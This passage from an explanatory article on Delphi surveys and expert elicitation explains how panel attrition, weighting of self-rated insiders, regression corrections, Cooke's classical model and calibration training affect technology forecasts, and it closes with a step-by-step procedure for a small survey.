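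For an importance ranking, the second round of this survey had little benefit and a considerable drawback. The ratings hardly moved, but the number of respondents fell from 4,309 to 1,933, and the average number of answers per topic fell from 64 to 29. If the spread of the ratings stays the same, this makes the standard error of each average about 50 per cent larger. NISTEP based its main analysis on the first round, mainly to keep minority opinions. It had in mind an earlier survey, in which some respondents wrote comments suggesting that high-temperature superconductors might come early, a few months before their discovery in 1986. The combined result could not reflect those comments.

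### Who returns for the second round

The panel also changes between rounds. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) studied this in Delphi'98, a survey for the German research ministry with over 1,000 topics in twelve fields of technology. In most fields, respondents with more expertise were more likely to return for the second round. They were also less willing to adopt the average view, so they contributed less to the convergence.

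Together, these two tendencies shift the result towards the insiders' view. Suppose 10 insiders expect solid-state batteries in cars by 2032 on average, and 30 outsiders expect them by 2038. The panel's average is then 2036.5. Nine insiders return for the next round, but only 18 outsiders do. Insiders now make up a third of the panel instead of a quarter, and the average falls to 2036.0 before anyone changes an answer. The outsiders then move halfway towards the reported average of 2036.5 while the insiders keep their dates, which brings the final average to 2035.5.

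The forecast has moved a year towards the insiders, half of it because participants dropped out and half because outsiders conformed. The gap between the groups has also shrunk, from 6 years to 5.25. Nobody in the example gave reasons, though a reader could easily take these changes as a sign that the insiders had won an argument. A second round of this kind makes the forecast worse if insiders are generally too optimistic, as Tichy suspected, and better if they know more than the outsiders.

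An insider who keeps an answer far from the average may do so because of knowledge or because of a stake in the technology. Dalkey's finding that holdouts were more accurate does not settle which, because his holdouts were mostly close to the median already, and the median was usually a better estimate than a typical member's answer.

In Japan's tenth survey, people who dropped out after the first round were slightly more likely to rate their expertise as high than those who returned (an average of 16 per cent per topic, compared with 12 per cent). Yokoo and Koshiba point out that the returners had answered more topics each, which may have taken them further outside their own fields. The change in the mix of respondents was small. If insiders' forecast dates differed from other respondents' by six years, it would move the average date by only about six weeks.

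The people who left differed from those who stayed in other ways, however. Even in the first round, their average importance ratings differed noticeably on 17 per cent of topics, and those who later left usually gave the higher rating. Asking the same people again changed the average by that much on only about 1 per cent of topics. The two groups' median predicted dates for use in society differed by more than a year on 59 per cent of topics, and those who stayed tended to give later dates. Much of this must be chance, because each group had only about 30 people per topic and the difference was statistically significant on only around a tenth of topics. Even so, a reader who compares the published totals of two rounds can mistake drop-out for a change of mind. Up to its ninth survey, NISTEP largely avoided this problem by getting more than 80 per cent of respondents to return.

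### When a split is stable

Organisers need a rule for when to stop asking. If they stop only when the panel reaches consensus, they may put a divided panel through more rounds until enough people give in or leave. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, whatever its shape. Their test has four steps:

1. For each grade, find the difference between the number of people who chose it in one round and in the next, ignoring the sign.
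2. Add up these differences.
3. Divide the sum by two, because a person who changes grade is subtracted from one and added to another.
4. Divide by the number of respondents.

They considered a distribution stable if the net change was below 15 per cent of participants, since about that share of the people who had already chosen the most common grade moved anyway. For one goal, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, a net change of six people out of 21, or 29 per cent. Between the second and third rounds, the differences added up to 4, a net change of two people, or under 10 per cent, so the answers had become stable.

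If 40 people split 16, 4, 0, 4, 16 across a five-point scale in one round and 15, 5, 0, 3, 17 in the next, the test gives a net change of two people, or 5 per cent. The panel is stable but still deeply divided. Scheibe and colleagues argued that such a result deserves special interest because Delphi tends to draw opinions towards the centre, and this panel has resisted. The organisers can stop and report two camps. If eight people had instead chosen each grade in the second round, the change would have been 40 per cent, and another round would be worthwhile.

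Eight of the nine transport goals passed the stability test by the third round. One was the goal with the falsified chart. Answers on this goal had changed by 38 per cent after the false feedback and then by 14 per cent. Stable answers may therefore still reflect earlier feedback. The 15 per cent limit also comes from a single small class and has no statistical theory behind it, as Scheibe and colleagues acknowledged. With 21 people, a goal passes with three net changes but fails with four.

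The test can also miss movement within the panel. If five insiders switch from 5 to 1 while five outsiders switch from 1 to 5, the distribution is unchanged and the test gives zero, although a count of individual changes would show ten reversals. Scheibe and colleagues preferred to measure the group because they wanted to know its opinion, but researchers interested in insiders should measure both group and individual changes.

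Their follow-up questionnaire suggests another reason not to press for consensus. Participants who had conformed most to the majority were less satisfied with the results. The researchers suspected that anonymity may have encouraged some people to change their answers while keeping their original views.

### Sackman's attack and the reply

RAND developed Delphi and also published the harshest criticism of it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He called conventional Delphi "basically an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and its consensus "manipulated group suggestion". He also objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complicated issues and unsystematic selection of experts, whose opinions were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople.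 He recommended that governments and companies stop using Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

The false-feedback experiments and Dalkey's conclusion that his groups converged too much both support the charge of group suggestion. But Sackman's verdict went further than his evidence. He had not surveyed all the applications, and he wrote that it was "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so it could fall short of professional standards and still give better answers than the available alternatives.

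*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, covers experiments that compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, in which people answer separately and researchers combine their answers without any feedback. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of the 14 comparisons that were not ties about once in 150 times. The count gives every study equal weight, whatever its size or quality, and studies in which Delphi failed may have been harder to publish. Even so, the count is good evidence that feedback usually does more than make people conform.

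The review answers Sackman better on accuracy than on consensus. A second round can bring the average closer to the truth while narrowing the spread far too much, as happened at RAND. The evidence on accuracy is also thin, and *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that validation studies are few and often fail to describe the relevant conditions. Sackman's complaints about questions and experts concern parts of a survey that feedback cannot repair. If a panel has misread a statement about "widespread use", a second round may only bring its members closer to agreement on the wrong question.

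## How panels check and correct for expertise

Organisers can correct for differences in expertise when they design, report and analyse a survey, but starting at the design stage takes the least work.

### Balancing the panel

Tichy wanted panels to mix people with different kinds of knowledge and different employers, as well as different self-rating grades. Organisers can get this mix by setting a quota for each technology, such as 10 insiders and 30 outsiders, and recruiting until they fill it. Using the same quota for every technology removes the composition effect if the panels still meet the quota in the last round.

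Mixing the two groups makes the forecast itself more accurate only if they err in opposite directions. In the earlier battery example, an equal mixture is exactly right if the battery arrives in 2035, but if it arrives in 2042, each additional insider makes the average worse. Tichy's advice is therefore a sensible hedge when nobody knows which group is right.

Quotas are hard to fill for small fields, which may have only six specialists in the country, and outsiders tend to skip obscure technologies. Organisers can ask each respondent to rate a few randomly chosen technologies as well as their own, with a "don't know" option. This gives every technology some outside respondents and makes it easier to compare respondents' standards later.

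### Peer ratings and publication records

Self-ratings can be checked against colleagues' opinions or publication records. This seems worth doing, since experts' capacity often goes unquestioned in the field, according to *Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020), a review of how foresight studies identify experts.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested peer ratings at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 experts, from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at .85, and they matched closely even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. Peers apparently relied on the same visible signs that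 people used to rate themselves, mainly years of experience, so a peer rating adds little to a self-rating.

Neither predicted accuracy well. In the first round, correlations between peer rating and accuracy ranged from −.22 to .39, and none was statistically significant. The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants and five to ten questions each, so a modest advantage for well-regarded experts could have gone undetected. After discussion, five of the six correlations were positive. Still, the group's average answer was usually about as accurate as the best-regarded member's, or more accurate.

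Publication records are also a poor basis for giving an expert's forecast more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has scored hundreds of experts' forecasts, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Publication records are still useful for recruiting insiders and checking self-ratings, because they can confirm that someone works on, for example, batteries.

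Nominations also help organisers find people they would otherwise miss. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked participants in a study of the Great Barrier Reef to name three experts. They also asked for three people whom nobody would call an expert but who might have some insight.

### Asking about wishes separately

If respondents rate probability and desirability separately, the organisers can check whether the insider gap is due to people who especially want the technology. Suppose 20 insiders give a technology an average of 4.2 for probability, while outsiders give it 3.2. The 12 insiders who consider it extremely desirable average 4.5, and the eight who are less keen average 3.75. Since even those eight are well above the outsiders, differences in enthusiasm can explain only part of the gap.

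This check relies on panellists rating desirability honestly, and it cannot show whether their wishes shaped their forecasts or the reverse. Organisers should therefore report the pattern without adjusting the forecast for it.

### Reporting each grade and a fixed mix

The simplest remedy after the survey is to publish the results for each self-rating grade, with the number of people in each. In the earlier example of technologies A and B, a reader who saw the separate averages would notice at once that both groups preferred B, and that B's insider average came from only five people. (Organisers who promised anonymity may have to merge very small groups, because colleagues could guess who the only two insiders at universities were.)

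Organisers can also publish a second ranking that averages insiders' and outsiders' ratings separately, then combines the two averages using the same weights for every technology. If the insiders' average gets a quarter of the weight, technology B ranks first.

The calculation takes minutes, but the organisers should choose the mix of insiders and outsiders before they see the answers. A mix with many insiders gives a lot of weight to small groups. If individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, B's score has a standard error of 0.17 when insiders make up a quarter of the mix and 0.24 when they make up half, because the five insiders then count as much as the 35 outsiders. If the highest-scoring item changes from one reasonable mix to another, the organisers should say so.

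### Giving insiders more weight

Some organisers give more weight to answers from panellists who rate their own expertise highly. This assumes that these panellists are more accurate, but RAND's experiments gave only weak and inconsistent support for that assumption. The weighting can also worsen any distortion caused by the panel's mix of members.

Suppose each insider counts three times. A's 20 insiders then count as 60 people out of 80, and B's five count as 15 out of 50:

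- A: (60 × 4.2 + 20 × 3.2) / 80 = 3.95
- B: (15 × 4.4 + 35 × 3.4) / 50 = 3.70

Weighting increases A's lead over B from 0.18 to 0.25, although insiders, whose opinions the weights were supposed to favour, prefer B. The weights raise insiders' share of the total weight from 50 to 75 per cent for A and from 12.5 to 30 per cent for B, which widens the gap between the two shares. Each insider would have to count for about 22 outsiders for B to take the lead. Organisers who trust only insiders should rank the technologies by insiders' average ratings, which put B first by 4.4 to 4.2.

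Weighting also makes the averages noisier. With triple weights, the 40 ratings of each technology are only about as informative as 32 equally weighted ones. The added noise is worth accepting only if insiders are much more accurate.

### Regression on technology, expertise and respondent

A regression can separate the influences on a rating:

rating = technology's value + respondent's generosity + insider gap (for insiders only) + noise

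A computer finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared noise terms. Without the generosity term, the A and B example is easy to check by hand. Insiders rate both technologies 1.0 higher than outsiders do, so the estimated insider gap is 1.0. Subtracting it from the insiders' ratings leaves A at 3.2 and B at 3.4, so B is ahead by 0.2.

| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.70 | 3.53 | A by 0.18 |
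| Insiders count three times | 3.95 | 3.70 | A by 0.25 |
| Fixed mix, a quarter insiders | 3.45 | 3.65 | B by 0.20 |
| Regression, insider gap removed | 3.20 | 3.40 | B by 0.20 |

The regression's scores are right only if insiders give higher ratings because they are biased. If they do so because they know more, the true values are closer to their ratings of 4.2 and 4.4, and a funder who supports everything above 4 would support both technologies instead of neither. B ranks first either way in this example because both groups prefer it.

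The regression can put the technologies in the wrong order when insiders and outsiders rank them differently. Suppose A's insiders had given it 4.6, so that insiders preferred A by 0.2 while outsiders still preferred B by 0.2. The regression assumes the same gap between insiders and outsiders for both technologies, so it would estimate this gap at about 1.28 and put B ahead by 0.10. That order is right if A's insiders are merely more biased than B's. If they know something good about A that outsiders do not, A should come first, and the regression has removed the effect of their knowledge along with the gap. A more flexible model could estimate a separate gap for each technology, but it would only reproduce the separate averages for insiders and outsiders, and the organisers would still have to choose between them.

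The generosity term is useful when people rate different technologies. If a chemist rates batteries a point higher than other people do, this could be an insider gap, but if the same chemist also rates embankments and fusion a point higher, they are probably just using the scale generously. The regression can separate these explanations only if respondents' choices of technology overlap. If chemists rated only batteries and civil engineers rated only embankments, higher ratings for batteries could mean either that the batteries were better or that the chemists were more generous.

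MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, tested a similar method on simulated assessments of 3,000 items by 15 assessors. Each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was the item's true value plus the assessor's bias and some noise. With two assessors per item, a plain average missed the true value by about 10 points. Averaging needed more than six assessors per item to bring the error down to 6 points, while a regression that allowed for assessors' biases needed two or three. Giving more weight to assessments made with higher confidence reduced the error by about another point. The simulation favoured the regression, because the scores followed its assumptions exactly and the assessors' stated confidence was always justified.

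The results were less clear in a real case, where eleven assessors had scored 43 applications for a university's research grants, with two assessors per application, and the top ten received money. The regression that used confidence ratings estimated that the most generous assessor scored about 18 points too high and the strictest about 25 points too low. Only five of its top ten applications were also in the top ten by plain average. A statistical comparison could not establish which model the data supported best, and MacKay and colleagues concluded that the panel needed a better design, with more overlap between assessors. They also warn that assessors may be more generous on topics where they feel confident. A single generosity term for each person misses this, so a technology survey needs a separate term for the insider gap.

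Regression is also useful for comparing groups of experts. In the earlier version of their study of energy costs, Nemet and colleagues included terms for the technology, the expert's employer and region, and how researchers had asked the questions. Experts' uncertainty was about 63 per cent greater for carbon capture than for solar power. If academics had mostly answered questions on carbon capture, someone comparing them directly with industry experts could have mistaken this difference for academic caution.

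### Cooke's classical model

None of these corrections shows who is right. Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, instead weights each expert by their answers to test questions from their field. The organisers know the true answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) based its test questions on past changes in food prices and then asked about future ones.

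Agreement ratings cannot go into this model directly, because they do not correspond to particular probabilities. If a respondent gives "solid-state batteries will be in routine use by 2035" a 4, neither outcome proves the rating right or wrong. The organisers have to ask for something they can score, such as a probability, or quantiles, which here are the years by which the respondent is 5, 50 and 95 per cent sure that the technology will have arrived.

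An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45 per cent in each of the middle intervals and 5 per cent above the highest quantile. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, turns this into a score for statistical accuracy, also called calibration:

statistical accuracy = probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

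N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have. The sum covers the four intervals, and χ² is a random variable that follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. For each question, the information score is Σ p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the question's whole plausible range that an interval covers. The expert's score is the average over all questions. The weight combines the two scores:

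weight = statistical accuracy × information, or 0 if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off

The organisers then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. In an invented example, three people answer ten test questions about battery prices and sales. The second column shows how many true values fell in each of the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

| | True values per interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Final weight |
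|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Engineer | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Company founder | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | under 1% |

The founder gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. Suppose the chemist gives solid-state batteries a 30 per cent chance of reaching a tenth of new cars by 2035, the engineer 50 per cent and the founder 95 per cent. The panel's probability is 58 per cent with equal weights and 38 per cent with Cooke's weights.

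In one version of the model, each expert's weight also varies by question. Experts who know less about a question can give a wider range, which lowers their information score and therefore their weight on that question. The width of the range then serves as a self-rating, but it helps only if experts can tell when they know less.

### Comparisons with equal weights

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results, so it could not show whether the weights would work on new questions.

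Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested Cooke's weights for combining expert forecasts across 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score for accuracy and information was on average 1.63 times as high.

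This is strong evidence that the weights improve the score, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If the differences were luck, two or three panels should have had an average accuracy in the top 5 per cent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts really are better than others at judging uncertainty, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

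Asking experts for ranges improved single best estimates more than weighting the experts did. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their combined distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as doing so with Cooke's weights. The typical error with equal weights was therefore only about 13 per cent larger than with Cooke's weights. Organisers have to combine whole distributions to get the benefit of ranges. If one chemist is nearly sure of 2030 to 2031 and another of 2040 to 2041, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2035 to 2036, which both consider unlikely.

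Weights based on a few test questions are also unreliable. In the example, the engineer's ranges missed three true values and the chemist's missed one, but that difference could easily be luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions cannot show whether experts are calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

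Similar questions make the problem worse. If all ten are about battery prices in the same year, an unexpected jump in lithium prices can push most of the true values outside everyone's ranges. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in each of three social-science studies were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

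Calleo's simulations also suggest keeping every expert and weighting them by their scores on the test questions. Organisers usually exclude experts below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on those questions. This tends to leave one or two experts with nearly all the weight, and in the simulations it was little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Keeping every expert, with weights based on their scores, reduced the error by 13 to 19 per cent.

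The model is too laborious for a survey with 836 statements, because somebody has to find good test questions in every field, explain quantiles to the experts and analyse the results. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing such a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. The model is better suited to a few forecasts on which a large decision depends.

### Calibration training

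Organisers can also try to improve the experts' answers before combining them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed about 63,000 probability estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less than 60 per cent of the time.

Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certain answers. Officials spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the control group. Lower scores are better, so this was a good improvement for so little time. But even the trained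 officials did worse on average than if they had answered "50 per cent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

About nine tenths of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, so the training mainly taught caution. Caution is valuable if someone will use the probabilities directly, but it may not affect a ranking. For example, if everyone moved each probability a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent, the order of the averages would stay the same. Training against overconfidence also does not correct optimism. The officials took only one survey, so the experiment could not show how long the effect lasted.

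Another tool guides people through repeated judgments instead of asking for a range directly. *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation* reports that the tool reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and actual success from more than 25 per cent to 7 per cent. The forecasts were for only 7 and 28 days ahead, so this is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

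Friedman's surveys also showed that the wording of a statement can bias the answers. For some questions, half the officials estimated the chance that a claim was true and the other half estimated the chance that the opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to about 100 per cent, but they typically added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine that a claim is true than that it is false. A Delphi survey that asks only whether technologies will arrive may therefore get answers that are too favourable from both insiders and outsiders. Organisers can check for this bias by giving a random half of the panel the opposite statement.

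### Predicting other people's answers

Some methods use respondents' predictions about the rest of the panel to look for knowledge that only a minority has. The economist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues developed the best-known versions, one of which selects the answer that is more popular than the panel predicted.

Suppose 40 people say whether solid-state batteries will be in at least a tenth of new cars by 2035, and also estimate how many of the others will say yes. Twenty-six (65 per cent) say yes, and on average they expect 85 per cent of the panel to agree. The 14 who say no expect 70 per cent to say yes. The panel's average prediction is therefore about 80 per cent, and the method selects "no" because more people chose it than the panel predicted.

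Some of the 14 may know about a manufacturing problem and also know that most people have not heard of it, so they expect to be outnumbered. Those who say yes would not know about the problem and would see little reason for anyone to disagree.

The surprisingly popular method works if the minority has better information. But insiders who are too optimistic about their own field may also know that outsiders are more sceptical. If they say yes and correctly predict that most people will say no, "yes" can become surprisingly popular even though the insiders have no better information. The method therefore cannot show whether insiders disagree with outsiders because they know more or because they are biased. In a technology survey, a surprisingly popular answer is best treated as a reason to read the minority's comments.

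### A procedure for a small survey

A team with little money can still use several of these checks. Hemming and colleagues ran their reef study remotely, using emails, a form and a teleconference. They emailed 305 people and had 76 participants, whom they randomly divided into eight groups. The participants estimated 14 future quantities, such as water temperatures. Groups' combined estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion between the rounds cleared up misunderstandings and improved the estimates further.

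A survey of about 40 people on ten technologies could proceed as follows:

1. Write one dated claim per technology and ask for the probability that it will come true. Ask about desirability in a separate part of the questionnaire.
2. Recruit people from different kinds of employers, and ask them to nominate both experts and well-informed non-experts. Aim for at least ten insiders on each technology, and check a few self-ratings against public records.
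3. Ask everyone to rate their expertise in each technology on a scale with concrete descriptions, and then to answer on all ten technologies, with a "don't know" option. This largely removes the effect of generous and strict respondents, but not differences in the share of insiders.
4. Put a short warning about overconfidence at the start.
5. Add about ten varied test questions whose answers will be known within a year. For each, ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and the chance that the true value lies within that range.
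6. Show the panel the results and the reasons people gave, let them revise their answers once, and keep both sets.
7. Publish the number of insiders and outsiders for each technology, both groups' answers, the plain ranking and a ranking with a fixed mix chosen in advance. Where the two rankings disagree, do not declare a winner.
8. When the answers to the test questions are known, compare insiders with outsiders on the questions from their fields.

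Ten test questions are too few to give each person a reliable weight, so the team should keep equal weights within each group. But 40 people will have given about 400 answers, which may be enough to show whether insiders' best guesses are closer to the truth and whether their ranges are too narrow. The comparison should use medians because Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' best guesses are sometimes so far off that an average may not stabilize even with many people. If the insiders do clearly better, the team has a reason to give their forecasts more weight next time, though a good record over one year is only modest evidence of how accurate they will be over the next ten.
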